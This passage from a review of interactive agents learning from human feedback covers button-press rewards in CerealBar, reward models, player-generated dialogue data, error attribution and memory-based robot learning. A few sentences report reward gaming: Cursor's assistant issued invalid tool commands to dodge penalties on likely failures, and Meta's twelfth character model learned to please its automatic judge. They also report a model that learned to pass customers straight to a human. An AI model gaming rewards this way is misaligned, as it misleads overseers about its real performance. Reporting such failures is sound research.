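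The researchers' own method, COACH, therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as it currently does. *V*(*s*) is the total it can expect if it follows its current behaviour from the start. The advantage of an action is *Q*(*s*, *a*) minus *V*(*s*). Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. For an agent that almost always takes the first route, the second has an advantage of about 3. Once the agent has switched to the third, that advantage falls to about −3, so a trainer can sensibly praise the second route early and criticise it later. The advantage of a good action also shrinks towards zero as it becomes a habit, which matches the way trainers gradually stop praising. MacGlashan and colleagues describe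 a robot test in which TAMER could unlearn a behaviour because it did not allow for this.

Later versions of both methods used deep neural networks. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent learned from the raw screen image. These agents learned one task at a time, whereas the CerealBar agent has to follow instructions it has never seen.

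### Turning button presses into rewards

Suhr and Artzi count each approving press as +1 and each disapproving press as −1. The reward for action *i* is

*r*ᵢ = sgn Σ { *f*ⱼ : *w*ᵢ < *u*ⱼ − *d* ≤ *w*ᵢ₊₁ }

Here *w*ᵢ is the time the player sees action *i* begin, *u*ⱼ is the time of press *j*, and *f*ⱼ is the value of that press. The constant *d* is 0.2 seconds and allows for the player's reaction time. The formula shifts each press back by *d*, adds up the values of the presses that then fall between the start of one action and the start of the next, and keeps only the sign of the total. If there are no presses, or if they cancel out, the action gets no reward.

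In this invented example, the agent starts one action per second, and the leader approves at 2.1 seconds, disapproves at 3.5, and approves twice, at 5.6 and 5.8. The last column shows the rewards after the researchers pass them back to earlier actions.

| Start | Action | Presses, shifted back 0.2 s | Reward | After passing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Turn left | None | None | +1 |
| 1.0 s | Forward | + at 1.9 s | +1 | +1 |
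| 2.0 s | Forward | None | None | −1 |
| 3.0 s | Turn right | − at 3.3 s | −1 | −1 |
| 4.0 s | Turn left | None | None | +1 |
| 5.0 s | Forward, onto the card | + at 5.4 s and 5.6 s | +1 | +1 |
| 6.0 s | Stop | None | None | None |

Without the delay, the first press would have counted toward the action at 2.0 seconds. The two presses at the end count as one, so an enthusiastic player has no extra influence.

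Players often wait to see where the agent is going before they judge it, so only 63.1% of actions in the real games received feedback. The researchers gave each action without a reward the reward of the next action that had one, looking up to eight actions ahead. This raised coverage to 82.2%, but it can penalize correct actions. In the example, the forward step at 2.0 seconds was correct but received the −1 from the wrong turn. Still, when the researchers checked the rewards for 100 instructions by hand, the error rate was about 7% both before and after the change.

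The researchers kept the error rate down with a few rules specific to the game. If the leader disapproved of a "stop" action, they did not apply that disapproval to earlier actions, since the agent may have moved correctly and just stopped too soon. If the leader disapproved when the agent stepped on a card, they discarded the actions that followed. They also discarded an approved step if it completed an invalid set of cards, because the invalid set showed that the approval was a mistake.

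### Training on an older agent's actions

Suhr and Artzi treat each action as a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a situation, chooses an action and tries to maximise the immediate reward for that action alone. In CerealBar, the situation consists of the instruction *x* and what the agent can observe, *o*. More ambitious methods estimate how an action affects all later rewards, but they usually need more data, and every game with a person costs time and money. For each example, training moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

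*c* · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *o*; θ)

A reward of +1 makes the action more likely in that situation, and a reward of −1 makes it less likely.

The weight *c* is necessary because the researchers retrain the agent after each round on the data from all previous rounds. Many of the rewards therefore apply to choices that an older version made and the new one might not. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the version that chose the action, the weight is

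*c* = min(1, π(*a* | *x*, *o*; θ) / π(*a* | *x*, *o*; θ₀))

Suppose an older agent turned left with probability 0.5 and the leader disapproved. If training has since reduced this probability to 0.05, the example is weighted by the ratio of the new probability to the old, 0.1, and has little further effect. Kojima and colleagues used this ratio only for negative examples. Suhr and Artzi applied it to positive examples too, but capped it at 1. If the probability of an approved action has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratio is 2 but the weight is 1. Without the cap, positive examples would get more weight as their actions became more probable, and the agent could overfit to what it already did well.

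The weight may also help with the problem seen with the virtual dog. CerealBar's formula records early praise for a mediocre move as +1 and never revises it, but that praise counts for less if the current agent rarely makes the move any more.

The agent in the game was a group of ten networks that voted on each action, and training each network took almost 29 hours on average on one graphics card. A leader's presses therefore had no effect on the agent during the same game and could improve only the version that players met in the next round.

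### Eleven rounds of play

The first agent learned from 8,790 instructions that people had followed in 456 games with each other. Suhr and Artzi then ran eleven rounds, which produced 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost about $15,944. After each round, crowd workers watched 800 of the completed instructions and judged whether the agent had done what the leader asked. Leaders could also press a reboot button to abandon a hopeless attempt, and the researchers counted every reboot as a failure.

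| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Average game score | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Actions with positive feedback | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Actions with negative feedback | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Instructions that ended in a reboot | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Games in which the leader agreed that the agent had completed every task | 27.7% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds. The researchers suspect that the network, a fairly small one built for an earlier version of the game, had reached the limit of what it could learn. In more than a third of the cases where the agent still missed a card by the end, the leader had written the instruction poorly.

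The leaders had good reasons to keep pressing the buttons. They knew that their feedback would train later agents, and the researchers paid a 50% higher bonus to workers who gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. Ordinary players would have no such incentive. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that even in a virtual-reality experiment about feedback buttons, 4 of 48 participants never gave feedback.

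### Did the agent improve, or the players?

Players also learn during an experiment like this. Over the eleven rounds, the share of instructions that mentioned exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share that mentioned several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Leaders also referred less often to landmarks such as trees and ponds. An agent that had learned nothing might still have scored higher in the last round because the instructions had become easier.

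To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi brought back the first agent, as Kojima and colleagues had done, and ran it alongside the last one. In 571 games, they paired leaders at random with one of the two agents, and the leaders did not know which. The first agent now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly, 3.7 percentage points more than in the first round, although it had not changed. The last agent carried out 83.6% correctly. The players' adaptation therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 16.9 points between the first agent's original score and the last agent's new one, or about 22%, which the researchers round to a fifth.

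The remaining 13.2 points are the difference between two agents that faced the same players at the same time. This is the best estimate of how much the agent learned from feedback. Comparing only the first and last rounds would have overstated it. But the comparison covers a pool of 108 paid workers, most of whom had practised, and Suhr and Artzi do not establish what would happen if complete newcomers joined later.

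### Fewer demonstrations and no criticism

The researchers spent about $16,769 more to compare five ways of training the agent. Each version played 200 games per round for up to five rounds, and the workers rotated among the versions.

Passing rewards back to earlier actions mattered less than the researchers had expected. After two rounds of feedback, the agent that used this step carried out 80.3% of instructions correctly, compared with 78.1% for one that used only the basic formula, but the agent using the basic formula soon caught up. Negative feedback mattered more. When the researchers discarded all of it, the agent reached 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the agent that learned from both kinds of feedback.

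Another version started with about a quarter of the demonstrations, 2,114 instructions from 144 games. It began at 34.8% and reached 64.2% in the fifth round, so feedback can improve even a weak agent. But the first players gave a positive rating to only 2% of their games with it. A developer who saves money on demonstrations this way could lose the players whose feedback the agent needs.

The last version learned only from demonstrations. After each round, it received as many new games between two people as the other versions had played with leaders. Over three rounds, it performed about as well as the agent that learned from feedback. This is a strong result for feedback, because a demonstration shows every correct step, while a button press conveys only approval or disapproval. Feedback probably did this well partly because it always concerns the agent's current behavior, including mistakes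 that no human follower would make.

### Learning without buttons

Players also reveal approval or disapproval in what they say next. If an agent misunderstands, they rephrase the request or type "not again", and if it succeeds, they often just continue. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used these reactions to train an agent in a game where a person describes several abstract shapes and the agent selects them from a set of ten. After each round, a language model read the conversations and labelled each of the agent's choices as welcome or unwelcome. The researchers had built the agent from the same model, so they did not need a stronger one to judge its choices.

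Over six rounds, the share of games the agent completed rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought the original agent back for the last round, it completed only 33% of games, so the players' adaptation explains very little of the gain. Pairs of people completed every game.

In this study, versions that learned only from positive signals did better than those that also used negative ones, the opposite of the CerealBar result. Chen and colleagues note that their agent has a very large number of possible moves, so ruling one out gives little idea of what to do instead. The CerealBar agent has five basic actions, so ruling out a left turn leaves only four. But the two studies also used different training methods, and Chen and colleagues' versions differed in method as well as signals, so the number of actions may not fully explain the opposite results.

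Chat services can collect explicit approval on a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, uses the heart emojis people attach to a model's replies.

### Judging recordings in a virtual playroom

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind collected far more judgements by having people rate recordings of play. They used a 3D playroom in which one player sets tasks or asks questions and the other responds. An agent first learned the second role by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. If a player asked the agent to put a toilet roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll might earn a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. The raters made about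 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings.

The researchers used these marks to train a reward model, a network that estimates how good the situation is at any moment. They could have asked raters to compare two recordings, but two free-form sessions may involve completely different rooms and requests. Instead, the model compares two moments in the same recording. If *U*(*t*) is its estimate at time *t*, the probability that a later moment *t*′ is better is

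σ(*U*(*t*′) − *U*(*t*)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability when the marks between the two moments are positive and lowers it when they are negative. The agent's reward for each step is then the change in *U*, so it earns points for progress and loses them for setbacks.

The agent practised by replaying old sessions. The program recreated the room and repeated the human player's recorded instructions, but the agent could act differently. This meant a person didn't have to take part in every practice session, but the recorded player could not answer questions or react to anything new.

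In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's attempts successful, just over nine-tenths of the rate for human players in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained only to imitate people. The researchers also trained an agent with automatic rewards for six simple kinds of task, such as placing one named object next to another. This agent did well on those tasks but struggled with requests that people came up with themselves.

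Abramson and colleagues then repeated the process for the instruction to build a tower. They collected 55,000 sessions, trained an agent, collected 66,000 more sessions with the new agent and trained again. Each round produced a better builder, and the second agent scored higher than people on this task. But raters tend to notice what has just happened. If they usually mark removing blocks from a tower as a setback, the agent may avoid removing them even when it has to rebuild the tower from the bottom.

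### Live ratings since 2024

More recent studies returned to live feedback and tested it on larger groups. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the method. Each spent ten minutes giving ratings by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while an agent learned games such as finding treasure in a maze. The agent added these ratings to the game's own reward. A second network learned to imitate the person's ratings and took over the rating when the ten minutes ended. In the two maze games, the agents had success rates up to 30% higher than those of agents that learned from the game's reward alone, but the advantage in a bowling game was slight.

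The right delay varied between games. Zhang and colleagues shifted the ratings back by one second in the maze games and two seconds in bowling, five to ten times as much as in CerealBar. People who did well on tests such as mentally rotating shapes trained better agents. A game that relies on its players' ratings would therefore give some players a worse companion than others.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the ratings from these 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Much as with the virtual dog, people seemed to reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within the same five-second window, during which a person's standards should hardly change. Ten ratings in a window give 45 pairs, and they counted a pair as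 a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the full range.

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each person's comparisons and then had all 50 models vote on which behaviour was better. Agents that continued learning from these votes did better in both maze games than agents trained with a detailed, expert-designed reward. With all 50 people included, the method without voting did slightly worse in the treasure game than the original method. Voting suits a goal that everyone shares, such as finding the treasure, but it would be a poor way to decide how bold a player's own companion should be.

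Some newer game agents need much less live approval. The SIMA Team still trains its agent in DeepMind's playroom, among other worlds, but automatic checks now supply the rewards for many tasks. People still judge whether recorded attempts succeeded, and the team uses these judgements to test the agent and calibrate its reward models.

Sony's researchers prepare for differences in taste before release. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West with a reward of the form

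*R* = *R*₀ + Σ *k*ᵢ *R*ᵢ

*R*₀ rewards success at the main task, each *R*ᵢ rewards a style such as saving fuel or fighting with a certain weapon, and *k*ᵢ sets how much that style counts. The agent practises with many values of *k*ᵢ, so a user can change these values after training and get a different style immediately. A negative value for saving tyres produced a driver that drifts around corners. But the designers had to write a reward for every style in advance, and the agent learns nothing from a player's reactions.

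### What a press cannot teach

Players approve or disapprove of something the agent has already done. Suppose a CerealBar leader types "take the scenic route", meaning a path around the pond. If the agent happens to go that way, approval makes it more likely to repeat those movements after the same words. If it goes straight across, the agent cannot tell from disapproval that the pond matters. It might eventually connect the phrase with the path after enough lucky attempts, while a player using a system like Voxelurn could define the phrase once. Suhr and Artzi accordingly describe their agent as getting better at following instructions and do not address learning new kinds of task.

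Disapproval does not show which component failed, so some researchers have asked players to identify it. Approval can mislead the agent if a player likes the result without noticing how the agent got it. Suhr and Artzi suggest starting with button presses that signal approval or disapproval, then gradually moving to feedback in words once the agent has a basic command of the language.

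## Tracing mistakes to a component and retraining between rounds of play

A player who watches an agent fail usually cannot tell whether it misread the sentence or missed an object, and retraining one component will not fix another. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) tested a way for people who know nothing about an agent's design to trace each mistake to the component that caused it.

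Their agent follows the same general plan as *CraftAssist* and shares a block world with a paid worker, who plays in a web browser. Only the semantic parser and the vision model learn. The vision model takes a description such as "yellow cube" and estimates the probability that each position in the world belongs to that object. The agent treats all positions above 80% as part of the object.

### Three questions after every command

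Workers could type whatever they liked within broad categories such as building and destroying. After each command, the interface asked them:

1. Did the agent carry out the task correctly?
2. Did it understand the command?
3. Did it see the objects you meant?

Workers could answer the second question without knowing what a parser is, because the interface showed them what the agent had understood.

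If a worker reported a misunderstanding, the system stored the command and passed it to a second group of workers, who wrote the correct logical form by answering one to three short questions about each part of it. If the worker reported that the agent had not seen the right object, the system also stored a snapshot of the world, and the second group marked the blocks that made up the object. The system then retrained the component at fault and released the agent again, with no engineer involved at any step of the loop.

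### A moat, a cube and a camel

For example, in the correct logical form of the command "dig a moat around the fort", the action is to dig, the shape is whatever "moat" refers to, and the location is around whatever "fort" refers to. If the parser drops "around", the agent might dig a hole inside the fort. The worker then answers that the task failed and, after reading what the agent understood, that the agent misunderstood the command. The second group adds the missing "around", and the corrected logical form becomes a training example for the parser.

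The parser may correctly interpret "move to the left of the cube" while the vision model fails to find the cube. The first version of the vision model learned from scenes that a script had filled with exact cubes, spheres and arches, so it might miss a lopsided cube that a player built. The worker reports that the agent understood the command but did not see the cube. Someone else then marks the cube's blocks in the snapshot, which becomes a new training example for the vision model.

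The agent fails at "build a camel" because it has no design stored under that name. The parser can get the command right, since it has the same structure as "build a box", and there is no camel in the world to recognise. A worker who answers accurately will therefore report a failed task but no fault in language or vision, and the annotators will receive nothing. The agent could then fail at camels in every round. To teach it one, a player would need another method, such as building a camel as an example or defining one in steps as Voxelurn players did. "Let's play chess" fails because the agent's internal language has no way to express it.

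### How well the workers found the fault

Sun and colleagues ran this loop 22 times and collected the following data on language errors:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All commands | 22,685 |
| Commands left after removing duplicates and invalid requests | 18,163 |
| Failures that workers reported | 7,461 |
| Failures that workers marked as language errors | 2,559 |
| Marked language errors that annotators finished in time for retraining | 2,403 |
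| Finished annotations that confirmed a real error | 2,138 |
| All known language errors, marked or not | 4,944 |

When workers blamed the parser, they were right in 2,138 of the 2,403 annotated cases (89%). But they marked only about 43% of the 4,944 known errors. The 43% is an estimate because the researchers could detect an unmarked error only if someone had annotated the command.

Some of these errors may have been invisible to the worker. If the parser drops "red" from "destroy the red cube" and there is only one cube, the agent still destroys the right one, but the mistake will matter as soon as somebody builds a second cube. Workers may also have skipped the question or wanted to move on.

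The researchers began collecting vision errors in the eleventh round. Workers marked 695, and annotators turned 469 of these into training examples, adding to the original 1,538. By subtraction, about 4,200 of the reported failures had neither a language nor a vision mark. Some came from rounds before workers could mark vision errors. Others presumably involved missing concepts, failed memory searches or faulty scripts, which the loop could not repair.

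### Why the agent needed its successes too

At first, the researchers trained the parser only on new commands that it had got wrong. This saved annotation work but caused what they call feedback effects. A parser that already handles "build a box" never receives that command as a new example, so nothing in the new training data reinforces the correct answer. The next version may then get the command wrong and need correcting again.

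Sun and colleagues switched to retraining on all the unique commands, including those the parser had understood. This raised annotation costs, because annotators now had to check the successes too. It also made the workers' marks less useful for choosing which commands to annotate. The researchers left balancing stability against annotation costs for future work.

Another problem was that the retrained models did worse on the original test set, though they did better on commands from live play. Researchers often call such losses forgetting, meaning that training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from earlier ones. In this case, the training set still included the old examples, but the new ones came from a different source. People had written most of the original commands by imagining what they might ask an agent, and a script had generated the original scenes. Live players gave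 several commands in a row and built irregular objects.

To repair the loss, the researchers added a final round of training on the original data alone. This "re-biased" version scored almost as well as the original model on the old test set and still beat it on the new one, though by a smaller margin than the version without the extra round. A developer would have to decide which test set better represents future players. If the old commands were only guesses about what people would say, a small loss on them may not matter much.

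The test commands also became harder from round to round. An unchanged copy of the original model did steadily worse as the researchers added new commands to the test set. In CerealBar, the instructions had become easier. In both cases, a developer who tested each version only on the commands from its own round would misjudge how much the agent had learned. Sun and colleagues avoided this by testing every version on the same final set, where the retrained models improved steadily. These tests measured the parser and the vision model separately, so they do not show how many more tasks the whole agent completed.

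### What a useful mistake costs

Each marked error cost money, and much of that cost depended on the interface. The researchers made four sets of changes, keeping the earlier ones each time:

| Change | Errors per dollar, relative to the start | Cost per error, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 1.0 | 100% |
| Shorter instructions, a few sentences at a time | 1.1 | 91% |
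| Status messages, and questions that workers had to answer before continuing | 2.5 | 40% |
| A familiar chat layout and a coloured light that rated the worker's performance | 3.1 | 32% |
| Lower base pay with a bonus for good performance | 3.5 | 29% |

The cost per error fell by 71% overall. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the starting figure comes from only 17 tasks, while each later figure comes from more than 100.

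The biggest increase came when the interface started requiring workers to answer. A game could hardly interrupt its players after every command, and if answering were optional, they would probably report even fewer than 43% of the errors.

The performance light depended on how many commands a worker gave and how much those commands differed from one another and from everyone's earlier commands. About two-thirds of workers reached the green band before the bonuses, and nearly all did afterwards. Workers also earned more for their time, even though each error cost less, and several found the task clearer and more enjoyable. But paying for unusual commands may fill the training data with requests that ordinary players would rarely make, which could partly explain why the test commands kept getting harder.

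Some workers tried to get paid without doing the task. Sun and colleagues made newcomers pass a short test to show that they could read the instructions and were not bots. The submit button stayed inactive until a worker met certain criteria, which the researchers did not fully disclose. They also blocked people who repeatedly performed badly and asked everyone to assess their own work. The bonuses also helped by making honest work pay better than cheating.

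### Volunteers in a fantasy game

People who play for fun have no financial reason to cheat, but they may leave as soon as they are bored. *Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) studied such volunteers in LIGHT, a free, text-based game that the researchers released on Facebook Messenger. The player and an AI model are assigned characters in the same location in a medieval fantasy world, and each takes six turns to talk in character. An automated judge awards the player stars for good acting. At the end, the player can travel somewhere new, wait for another character, switch to a new role or stop.

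When the researchers froze the data, 13,188 people had played 41,131 of these conversations and written 230,992 lines. The researchers trained new models only on the players' lines, assuming that an engaged player would reply sensibly even when the model wrote nonsense. Training on the model's lines instead lowered accuracy on players' conversations from 86% to 74%.

For safety, the released models did not write their own replies but picked them from a vetted collection. The researchers therefore tested how often a model could identify the line a person had really written among 20 candidates, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time:

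| Training data | Players' conversations | Paid workers' conversations | Paid workers' conversations in new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers only | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| Plus 50,982 examples from players | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
| Plus another 180,010 from players | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

Unlike the block-world agent, these models improved on the old tests as well as the new one. They had mostly learned how players talk. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as paid workers did, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often. They also said much less about crops and harvests, so a model trained only on paid conversations would have learned to discuss a topic that few players wanted to talk about.

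The practical benefit to players was modest. The researchers measured how often people started another conversation after finishing one, and adding player data raised this rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Using a model about seven times as large lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger model contradicted itself less and stayed on topic more, but paid evaluators flagged more than twice as many of its lines as repetitive or boring.

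### Cheap lines and expensive answers

Shuster and colleagues spent money on advertisements instead of wages, and a line of dialogue cost them about a fifth as much as one from paid workers. That figure includes the AI model's lines, which make up half of the LIGHT conversations and were not useful for training. If only lines written by people are counted, each cost about two-fifths as much as a line from paid workers.

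Data from players also suited the game better. With equal amounts of training data, the model scored 83.59% on players' conversations after learning from players and 80.63% after learning from paid workers. Reaching that lower score with paid data cost more than eight times as much. Testing on players' conversations favours data from players, but players are the people the agent has to talk to. The costs exclude designing the game, which a studio with an existing game would already have paid for.

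*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that offering players several ways to continue, instead of one, raised the share who kept playing by 3.3 percentage points with the same model. People also stayed longer after seeing the same advertisement when the model was better, so better models made data cheaper and testing a bad model was expensive.

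Volunteers varied in how much effort they put in, and conversations with higher acting scores made better training data. Even so, removing the lowest-scoring conversations reduced accuracy from 87.06% to 86.69%, and a stricter filter reduced it to 85.38%. The low-scoring players were mostly careless or in a hurry, and people who deliberately sabotage the training would require different filters.

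LIGHT's volunteers improved a single model by playing the game, without having to diagnose errors or write logical forms. A studio could combine the two approaches by letting players report failures and paying a smaller group to find the causes, but someone would still need to check apparent successes.

### Letting a model find the fault

AI models could take over some of this diagnosis. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together, and asked them to find the earliest step that caused the failure. Five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, identified the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases. They found the right step in 43% to 52% of short records (9 steps on average), but in only 25% to 39% of longer ones (29 steps on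 average).

These figures are not directly comparable with the workers' 89%, which measures how often the workers were right when they blamed the parser. The workers had also just watched the failure and knew what they had wanted, whereas a model reading a record afterwards has to infer the player's intention.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery that already diagnoses failures automatically. An outside AI model checks the conversations of the company's own model for failures, then attributes each one to that model, a tool, a written procedure or the surrounding software. If the fault lies outside the company's model, the people responsible for that component repair it. A similar system in a game could at least send "build a camel" to a designer.

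If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision and prepares a verified repair. The model then answers again from that point. A second copy of the model, which can read the diagnosis and the repair, supplies probabilities for each piece of the answer, and training moves the first copy's probabilities closer to the second's. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace.

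Simpler ways of learning from the repairs failed. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small batch collapsed during training. Another method, which trains a model to prefer the repair to the original answer, taught it to hand customers straight to a human. It passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method with two copies. Sun and colleagues' early parser had a milder form of the same problem, since a small set of mistakes is a poor guide to everything else a model should do.

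The service's rules also change, so a reply that was correct last month may now be wrong. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure by the rules in force when it happened and include several versions of the rules in the training data. A new model replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well in simulated conversations based on the latest rules, performs acceptably in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and gets a person's approval. Games whose mechanics change regularly would need similar checks.

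### Retraining every few hours

Some services now retrain far more often than the block-world agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company Cursor updates its programming assistant about every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from people's work with the current version.
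2. It converts their reactions into rewards, for instance according to what happens to the assistant's edits.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. It runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline.

Because the cycle is short, almost all the feedback concerns the version in training, so the team has less need to correct for an older version's choices than Suhr and Artzi did in CerealBar. In Cursor's randomized test of different versions, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that an earlier Cursor system, which suggests code as people type, had an even shorter cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours and more than 400 million requests a day to learn from.

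A poor choice of which interactions to learn from can also teach bad behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its assistant issued an invalid tool command. Because the assistant received no penalty for these commands, it learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now includes those examples as failures.

Few games could match this pace. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy and that progress requires large batches of it. LIGHT's players wrote about 2.7 million words in total, far less than Cursor collects for a single update.

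Meta worked more slowly on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. The team tested each of those eight on randomly chosen users for seven days, and all but one increased how much people used the characters. To keep popular characters from dominating the training data, the team capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%. It also filtered out unsafe material and identifying details before annotators saw the data.

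The twelfth version was the exception. In live use, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. The team trains its models with an automatic judge that predicts which replies people will prefer. The judge rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The model had learned to score well with the judge on one kind of conversation. Nie and colleagues now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They also still rely mainly on trained annotators for their rewards, because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

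## Keeping what was taught in memory without retraining

Cursor's assistant needs about five hours and billions of tokens to learn from its users. An agent built on a language model can keep a single lesson much sooner by writing it down. The model's weights stay fixed, and the software around it adds the stored note, rule or program to the prompt when it becomes relevant. The process usually has four steps:

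1. After a correction, a success or a failure, the agent writes down what to do next time.
2. It indexes the entry, for instance by the action and the object involved.
3. When a similar situation comes up, it retrieves the entry and reads it before acting.
4. If the entry fails or conflicts with another, the agent revises or drops it.

### From one toaster to other doors

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai et al., 2026) describes MEMO, a robot system that learns from corrections in ordinary language, such as "no, you need to rotate more" when the robot is struggling with a toaster door. A language model first paraphrases the correction to remove details that would not apply elsewhere. For example, it might shorten an instruction to grab the handle at position (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to "move to the door handle". It also tries to draw broader lessons from corrections. If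 someone complains that the robot hit the table, MEMO can store a general rule about keeping a safe height above it.

MEMO indexes the toaster correction by its action, "open", and its objects, "toaster" and "door". It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. Before a new subtask, it scores every entry:

*r* = (λ₁ cos(*q*ₐ, *v*ₐ) + λ₂ cos(*q*ₒ, *v*ₒ)) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

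Here *q*ₐ and *q*ₒ are the embeddings of the new action and object, *v*ₐ and *v*ₒ are those of the stored entry, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two comparisons. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match. In an invented example with equal weights, the robot now has to open an oven. The action matches perfectly (1.0) and the object fairly well (0.6), so the toaster entry scores 0.8. If the robot had to wipe the toaster instead, the matches might be 0.3 and 1.0, for a score of 0.65. A system that retrieved every entry scoring above 0.6 would return the advice to rotate more in both cases, although it helps only with the oven.

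The model reads the retrieved entries and writes new code for the subtask. If the code works, MEMO replaces its fixed values with inputs and stores it too. A background process later groups related entries, removes repeated or contradictory advice and combines the rest. Several people's corrections about doors could become one general function that takes the handle's position and the door's dimensions. On tasks it had not seen, MEMO succeeded more often than a system that only retrieved relevant feedback. The system in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) had already reused stored corrections on similar tasks, but Christie and colleagues point out that it could only adjust the skills it started with.

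### How well corrections carry over

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much correcting a stored lesson saves. Their system, ARCHITECT, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs for a robot arm. Six people first taught it to place a cup upright on a table. When a step failed, they corrected it with remarks such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". ARCHITECT turned each correction into a short rule or code pattern, and loaded all these rules and patterns into the prompt before writing its next program.

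The second task was to place a box upright on a shelf. The robot asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial with no stored lessons, but only 0.83 times with the participant's own corrections from the first task. Three of the six participants did not have to correct it at all when it had those corrections. When nobody was available to help, the robot failed for all six participants without the stored corrections and succeeded for four with them. Both tasks involve standing an object upright, so the gain might be much smaller on less similar tasks.

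The robot seemed to do better on the second task when people had corrected it more on the first. It succeeded without help for all three people who had corrected it at least twice, and for one of the three who had corrected it once. The component that proposes grasps is unreliable, and if a poor grasp happens to work, nobody corrects it, so the robot has no lesson to use when a similar grasp fails later.

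People also gave better corrections than a model did. In another experiment, an expert corrected the robot during up to five practice attempts at each of eight tasks, and the robot then succeeded in 65 of 80 test attempts. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the robot succeeded in 30 of 80. For instance, a person could see that the gripper was releasing an object too far above the surface because of a depth sensor error. The model had trouble detecting this from camera images, although a newer model might do better.

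### Turning an answer into a preference

A person can also teach an agent by answering its questions. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, software that lets a language model control different robots. In one demonstration, a user asks for a bottle of water when there is none, and the robot asks which of the available drinks to bring instead. Thea can store settled answers as standing preferences so it does not ask the same question twice.

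Thea takes notes during a task and decides what to keep once the task is over. Preferences, conventions and general lessons go into a text file that the model reads before every later decision. Lessons about a particular tool go into a separate file, and a summary appears beside the tool's description. For example, one lesson about opening drawers is that if no gap appears, Thea should move forward before trying again. The model scores each possible entry, and Thea saves only those above a confidence threshold.

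Thea waits until the end of a task to save a lesson, which gives it more evidence than a verdict on one action. Its automatic judge correctly assessed 93.3% of 90 moments from robot recordings, but every mistake counted a failed or unfinished action as a success. A system that saved a lesson after each verdict would therefore sometimes store a method that had not worked.

Storing a correct answer as a lasting preference can be a mistake. Someone who chooses juice because the water has run out may still want water tomorrow, so the memory entry needs to include the circumstances. Wang and colleagues tested Thea as a whole and did not measure how often its stored preferences were right.

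### Learning from failures in Minecraft

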